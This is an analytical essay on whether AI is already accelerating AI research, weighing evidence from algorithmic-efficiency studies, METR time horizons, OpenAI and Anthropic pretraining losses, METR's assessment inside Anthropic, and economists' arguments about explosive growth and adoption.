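Some of what looks like software progress may have depended on having more chips. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. They estimated from other studies that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold, for a total of less than a hundredfold.

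Much of the gap came from algorithms that improve efficiency more in larger training runs, such as the transformer. In experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an older network design, the LSTM, to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 1/29 as much to reach a harder one. At the largest training scale of 2017, the transformer's estimated advantage was 77-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a more extreme hypothetical in which an algorithm doubles efficiency in a tiny run and multiplies it a thousandfold in a huge one.

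Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = MIN(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing while T stays at 10, but if T then rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. An outsider who saw only the result might credit the algorithms, although the jump also required more compute.

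They reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to build larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of the chips they have, as some university laboratories already do. Today's supply of compute is also enormous, so an explosion that began with it could use many algorithms that would fail on a small computer. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues therefore weaken the case that software progress would continue at past rates on fixed hardware, but they don't show that it would stop.

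### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), accepts that AI already helps improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields. He expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive figures for AI's contribution. Companies also need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, so they may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. In September 2026 he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

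Naam's main claim is that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He measures the loop with Cunningham and colleagues' model, so his claim can be checked against their figures.

They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. They also find that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, that gain must double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

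Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the loop needs about 3.6 doublings of research effort over those 16 points. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is two doublings. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

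| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |

Naam's range fits the lower end of the survey. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research effort includes compute as well as people's productivity. Both points support Naam. On these assumptions, the loop was too weak to sustain itself even if the engineers were right.

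The calculation is a less reliable guide to what happens next, because it averages over the whole period. Suppose research effort did rise fourfold, but the first eight points raised it by only 20 per cent and the last eight produced the rest of the increase. Each recent point would then have raised research effort by about 16 per cent, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, though they cannot say how fast.

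The result is also sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point. A fourfold gain would then be enough to sustain the loop, but a twofold gain would not. However, research effort may also be growing faster than before, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

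Naam is therefore probably right that the loop could not sustain itself over the whole period, but a gap of five to ten times is only one of several plausible estimates. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wrote in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that he had become increasingly sceptical that AI safety debates should revolve around this question.

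### Which limits would cap progress?

As long as people must do the research tasks that AI cannot, their pace will limit the speed of research. If software progress required frontier-sized experiments, it would also depend on the supply of chips, unless researchers became much better at extrapolating from small tests. Algorithms that work only at large scale would have a similar effect. Progress could still be very fast within these limits.

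Training time seems more likely to slow the feedback loop than to stop it, because companies can shorten training runs or get more improvement from each generation of models. Slow feedback in fields such as biology would delay progress in those fields but need not hold back AI research. Limits on coordination could slow or stop the loop, depending on how quickly the tools for dividing up work improve.

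Nobody has yet measured that rate of improvement, and the two estimates of σ support opposite conclusions. Researchers don't know which tasks will take longest to automate. AI companies could provide some of the missing evidence with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

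## Is AI progress already speeding up, and is AI the cause?

AI already does part of AI research, so if the feedback loop is strong enough to matter, it should be starting to affect the pace of progress. Several measurements show faster progress, but they differ on when the change began and how large it was. Any speedup could also have other causes, such as more chips or better ideas from human researchers.

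### Time horizons

METR measures AI ability in units of human working time. It collects software tasks, measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do each one, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours, and 10 per cent of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon is two hours, although the model may finish such a task in minutes. It is far from reliable at that length, and on the same curve it would succeed 80 per cent of the time only at tasks that take a person about half an hour.

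METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. In one year, a five-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours at the old rate and 54 hours at the new rate.

The newest models are hard to place on this scale. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean hardly any progress since Opus 4.5, while the high end would already far exceed her forecast for December.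 METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long people would take.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time people need. Tasks that take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the faster doubling could come from models passing through this two-to-30-minute range.

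METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from the benchmarks predicted. This finding is more important than the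 gap, which would not by itself contradict rapid growth because both horizons could double at the same rate.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Pretraining loss avoids one of these problems, because a model can keep getting better at predicting text long after it can answer every question on an exam correctly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction underlies most other advances in AI.

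OpenAI measured how well 13 models predicted a fixed sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of their training data. It reported each model's loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of code that actually came next. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms averaged over fragments, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of 40 per cent, and the later model 47 per cent.

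In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The curve's exact shape may be wrong. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the break in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

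The sevenfold figure also comes from comparing 2026 with an unusually slow period for pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. If loss had fallen evenly from GPT-3.5's 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in late 2026, it would have dropped by about 0.057 a year. The recent rate is only 2.7 times that.

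In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have done any of the research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could use the accumulated ideas, and chips it had been unable to exploit, in several quick rounds of larger training runs. In Dafoe's terms, this would be an overhang. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its models' loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, whereas growing help from AI could keep it falling quickly.

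### Anthropic's losses and the missing break

Anthropic's curve is a partial check, because Anthropic did not have the same two-year stall. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, lists the losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

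| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses were measured differently, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 (0.313 in March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), by about 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview (April 2026), and by about 0.043 a year from there to the November internal model. The last rate is 2.4 times the first, but that ratio is probably too high, because the last rate compares a released model with one that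 Anthropic was still using only internally. Anthropic's progress in pretraining therefore seems to have sped up, but much less sharply than OpenAI's. This makes it more likely that a backlog explains at least part of OpenAI's break.

The table also shows that loss is an incomplete measure, because a company can make its models much more capable without improving pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

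The loss of OpenAI's models seems to have begun falling much faster in 2026, but broad measures of ability did not show a similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion, made on 5 December, that this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token, whereas most benchmarks let it write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In 2024 and 2025, training may have mainly improved that reasoning, so scores rose while loss barely moved. If better prediction contributed more of the improvement in 2026 and better reasoning less, loss could fall sharply while scores kept rising at their usual rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its normal reports.

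### METR's study inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the most direct study of the feedback loop, which METR carried out inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

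METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is how quickly AECI scores have risen since October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
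| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR could not establish why the last figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The main estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

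dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test this idea. A jump at Mythos Preview fitted the data well, but only if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before. If that reading is right, METR's 1.9 combines a single large gain with a smaller change in the underlying rate. The forecasting essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Mythos Preview probably belonged to a new class of larger models, so the jump could have come partly from extra compute and might not be repeated.

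Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

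Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, although its public wording obscured this. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

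### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it was very uncertain about the figure. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Later disclosures support that conclusion. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits algorithms for most of the recent growth in capability.

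However, companies use compute for research as well as for final training runs. In a reply to METR, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. For example, suppose that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of their product. If a company has 2.5 times as much research compute as its old trend would have given it, its pace rises by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. Its researchers then need to become only 1.6 times as productive for the pace to double, so compute alone accounts for more than half of the extra progress.

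The split between labour and compute is partly arbitrary, because the two inputs affect each other. A company may be able to use 2.5 times as much research compute only because AI agents can set up and monitor the additional experiments, and the agents would have less to do without the extra chips. The distinction still matters for future progress, because AI can supply more labour as soon as it improves, while adding chips takes money and time.

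If AI really is responsible for most of a doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in several steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
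2. Software research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to maintain the pace keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold increase.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But both figures could be too high. Cotra's assumes that AI caused the acceleration, and the staff's relies on people judging their own productivity, which they do poorly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was sceptical of a fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview, because METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic itself attributed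 the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities to human research.

A doubling has also happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, around the time developers began to train reasoning models in 2024. The fourth came from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent training had not focused on. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with the change.

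The blogger nostalgebraist noticed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that almost all of this acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores kept to their old trend through 2024 and then rose about twice as fast from late 2025. Each company had therefore sped up once, by a similar amount. If large-scale training in reasoning explains OpenAI's change, the same method might explain Anthropic's a year later. Anthropic did release a reasoning model in February 2025, well before its trend changed, but it may not have scaled up the method until later. Better training methods and automated researchers would both make the public index rise faster, so the index can't distinguish between these explanations, though METR's redacted evidence might.

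### What AI does in the companies' research

AI now almost certainly does much of the routine work at AI companies, judging by their own figures. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. On the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Speeding up one program this much does not make research 52 times as fast, but a company can use the compute it saves for further experiments.

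The typical Anthropic engineer now contributes about eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If coding is half of an engineer's work, the other half has not sped up, and output is proportional to the square root of coding multiplied by other work, then eight times as much code would make the engineer about 2.8 times as productive. If AI's code is so verbose that the real increase in coding is only fourfold, the engineer would be twice as productive.

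Surveys give similar numbers and have similar problems. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically estimated that AI had tripled their speed but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged this before. Randomised experiments would be more reliable, but AI has become so useful that they are difficult to run. When METR (2026) tried to compare tasks that developers did with and without AI, one developer admitted to holding back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them by hand. Leaving out such tasks would make AI look less useful than it is.

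Anthropic's researchers disagree about how close AI is to doing a colleague's job. In an internal survey of 18 of them, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it, and nobody thought this was possible for Opus 4.6. Todd says Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if the researchers discussed the question more.

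Work that depends on judgement is harder for AI to take over. METR had models design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

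A company could gain a great deal from AI that carries out and refines its researchers' ideas, even while people supply most of the original ones. This would explain how the pace of progress could double before AI can do the whole job. Progress would still be limited by how quickly people come up with original ideas, though the evidence for this limit covers only two kinds of task, and the models are improving quickly.

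### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that the acceleration will compound, because AI may have sped up progress only once.

In Cunningham and colleagues' July 2026 model, the loop sustains itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15 per cent when r is 1, or about 7 per cent when r is 2.1.

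The later figures allow a rough update. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, whose AECI score was probably close to Fable 5's 169.9 because the two models had the same pretraining loss. By the autumn, staff reported a 12-fold gain, and the company's best internal model scored 181.8. Reported productivity therefore tripled over about 12 points, or roughly 10 per cent a point. If labour and compute matter equally, research effort rises by only about 5 per cent a point.

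| What counts as research effort | Gain per point | Threshold if r = 1 | Threshold if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Labour and compute equally | 5% | 15% | 7% |

The loop passes the threshold only in the most favourable case, where r is high and compute for experiments is not a constraint. In the least favourable case, it would need to be about three times as strong. This calculation assumes that the staff's estimates are accurate and that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch AI's, so it gives only a rough distance to the threshold. It does suggest that the gap is much smaller than the five- to tenfold one Naam described in September, but that the loop is probably still too weak to keep accelerating without more chips and people.

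Those inputs are still growing, so progress can speed up before the loop can sustain itself. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The newest data may show some acceleration. Anthropic's internal models rose from 175.8 index points in August to 186.3 in November, a rate of 42 points a year, compared with about 29 points a year in METR's trend for the company since October 2025. But the faster rate is based on only three models, and one unusually good model could account for the difference.

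## How quickly could the economy and science change?

An AI company can put a better model to work on its own research within days. Farms, hospitals and steelworks change much more slowly, and far more people depend on them. AI that could do most paid work and most invention would meet both Karnofsky's and Dafoe's definitions of transformative AI. How soon it changed people's lives would depend on how readily progress in software led to progress in the physical world.

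### Why growth might explode

Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns because people have to work with them. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry. If the lorries drive themselves, the firm can grow as fast as it can buy lorries. Economists who think growth could explode apply this reasoning to the whole economy. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, a country could turn its output into machines that produce more output, without waiting for its population to grow.

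Suppose a fully automated economy produces 40 units of output a year from every 100 units of machinery. It invests a fifth of that output, or 8 units, while 5 units of machinery wear out. The stock of machinery grows by 3 per cent a year, and so does output. Full automation therefore produces unusual growth only if the economy also invests more or gets more from each machine.

| Yearly output from 100 units of machinery | Growth if it invests 20% | Growth if it invests 50% |
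|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 80 | 11% | 35% |
| 160 | 27% | 75% |

Rapid change is plausible in both the economy and science. High returns would attract investment in machines that replace labour, and automated research would keep improving those machines. Each improvement would raise the growth rate again, until something other than labour ran short.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed a dozen arguments for and against this outcome. They define explosive growth as roughly ten times the rate typical of today's most advanced economies, or about 20 to 30 per cent a year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100. They think many objections are weak because nobody has worked out the numbers. For example, physical limits must stop growth eventually, but critics rarely show how much growth could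 accelerate first. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against confidence in their own estimate, since it relies on economic models that nobody has tested under such conditions.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that includes some of the friction missing from the machinery example. In the model, AI progress depends on compute and algorithms and leads to the automation of work. Investment responds to economic conditions, but expanding quickly adds costs. Anyone can change the assumptions online, so the model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting when changes will happen.

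### Weakest links

Charles Jones, whose work lies behind the growth model of AI research, expects much slower change. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), he and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti argue that the scarcest tasks hold back the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. If AI made software unlimited, people would still need nurses, roofs and electricians. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain like this:

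output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here, s is the share of the economy that AI makes infinitely productive. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how well an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

| What AI makes infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.007 times the output | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
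| Half of all paid labour (33%) | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Almost everything (95%) | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti favour a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by only about 18 per cent. This calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, which is too pessimistic over more than a few years. If everyone whose work AI had taken over moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the number of people doing those tasks would double. On the same assumptions, output would then rise by about 48 per cent, which would be an enormous but one-time gain.

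For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over new tasks. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti simulated this process in two ways and got very different results. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than with a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

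In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether AI eventually automates everything or leaves 3 per cent of tasks to people. Economic history is therefore a poor guide to whether growth will eventually explode.

The historical estimates are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that in American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1. Bayesian Investor argues in a blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most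 of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects it to have only modest effects on growth in the medium term. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the dangers, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. For example, AI that is superhuman only at software might do little for national income but still allow someone to cripple the financial system.

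### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to what AI can do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. A laboratory can make a sudden advance in methods, but companies still have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around those products.

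Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to do much for productivity, and their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much only when they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

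The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic system, but doctors can open a chatbot without permission. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), cite a medical association's survey in which only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The gap is probably so large because the surveys counted different things as use. Neither figure measures how much doctors' work has changed.

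Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about the economy as a whole, where a firm often cannot benefit from AI until its suppliers, customers and regulators also change. But the AI Futures Project is more convincing about power. It argues that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a country could gain a military advantage while most of its offices worked much as before.

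We also can't infer much about later years from a slow start. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if it turns out to be unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they don't think better AI design can remove obstacles outside the AI. They have kept to this position. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't".

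### Experiments, factories and regulation

Some of those obstacles would delay progress without reducing it much. A trial that tests whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, even if a very capable AI designed the drug. But if AI produced ten times as many good drugs, hospitals could test them side by side, and after the delay ten times as many would reach patients each year. The limit would then be the supply of volunteers and medical staff. Economic policies are harder to test side by side because a country can try only a few at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that societies will or should allow experiments on people to expand rapidly.

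Learning is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took over two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay mainly reflects how much data today's AI needs. This reply is reasonable for driving, where one well-trained system can be copied into every car, but less convincing for industries in which the necessary knowledge is unwritten and differs between firms.

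The need to build factories could also slow change. Astral Codex Ten imagines someone bringing the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone's help, the Romans would first need coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchips, and each industry would depend on the ones before it. A very capable AI might find shortcuts or design machines that build the missing factories. This argument has gone on for so long because nobody knows how many steps such an AI could skip.

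Robots could shorten the process if they could make more robots. A million robots would become a billion in about ten years if their number doubled every year, or in about thirty if each doubling took three years. The doubling time depends on whichever part takes longest to manufacture, which could be the chips. Even the AI Futures Project concedes that robots and factory refits are a greater barrier than office work, though it does not consider them insurmountable.

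Energy would also limit growth. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy that grew by 30 per cent a year would need about 14 times as much energy after ten years. Efficiency gains would reduce that figure, but companies and governments would still have to build power stations far faster than they normally do.

Regulation is harder to predict because governments can change it quickly but often don't. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. A government that feared falling behind a rival might remove regulatory obstacles for weapons or chip factories long before it did for medicine.

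These delays also affect the balance of power. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it became a lead of centuries in weapons technology. It would matter far less if both sides had to spend ten years building the factories.

### Davidson's 2023 forecast

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how long the transition from partial to full automation by AI would take. He measured it from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. As Astral Codex Ten reports, his best guess was about three years, with superintelligence at most a year later. He gave a 10 per cent chance that the transition would take less than three months and a 20 per cent chance that it would take more than ten years.

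The forecast was about what AI could do, not what people would use it for. Davidson expected use to spread from 20 per cent to over 95 per cent of tasks in around ten years, because organisations adapt slowly, workers whose jobs are threatened resist, and people are cautious about handing over decisions. His view of adoption was therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the three-year figure suggests.

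In his model, bottlenecks are weaker than Jones and Tonetti believe. The value he used for AI research is equivalent to a σ of about 0.67. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, that would make the gain from automating a third of the economy 125 per cent instead of 18 per cent. Much of the disagreement over explosive growth is about the value of σ, which economists have had to estimate from economies in which people still did a large part of the work.

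Some of Davidson's dates already look too late. He guessed that investment in AI would surge around 2034 and that human-level AI would arrive around 2043, but the surge in investment came about a decade early. It is harder to judge whether AI has reached the 20 per cent mark, because there is no agreed way to measure this across the economy.

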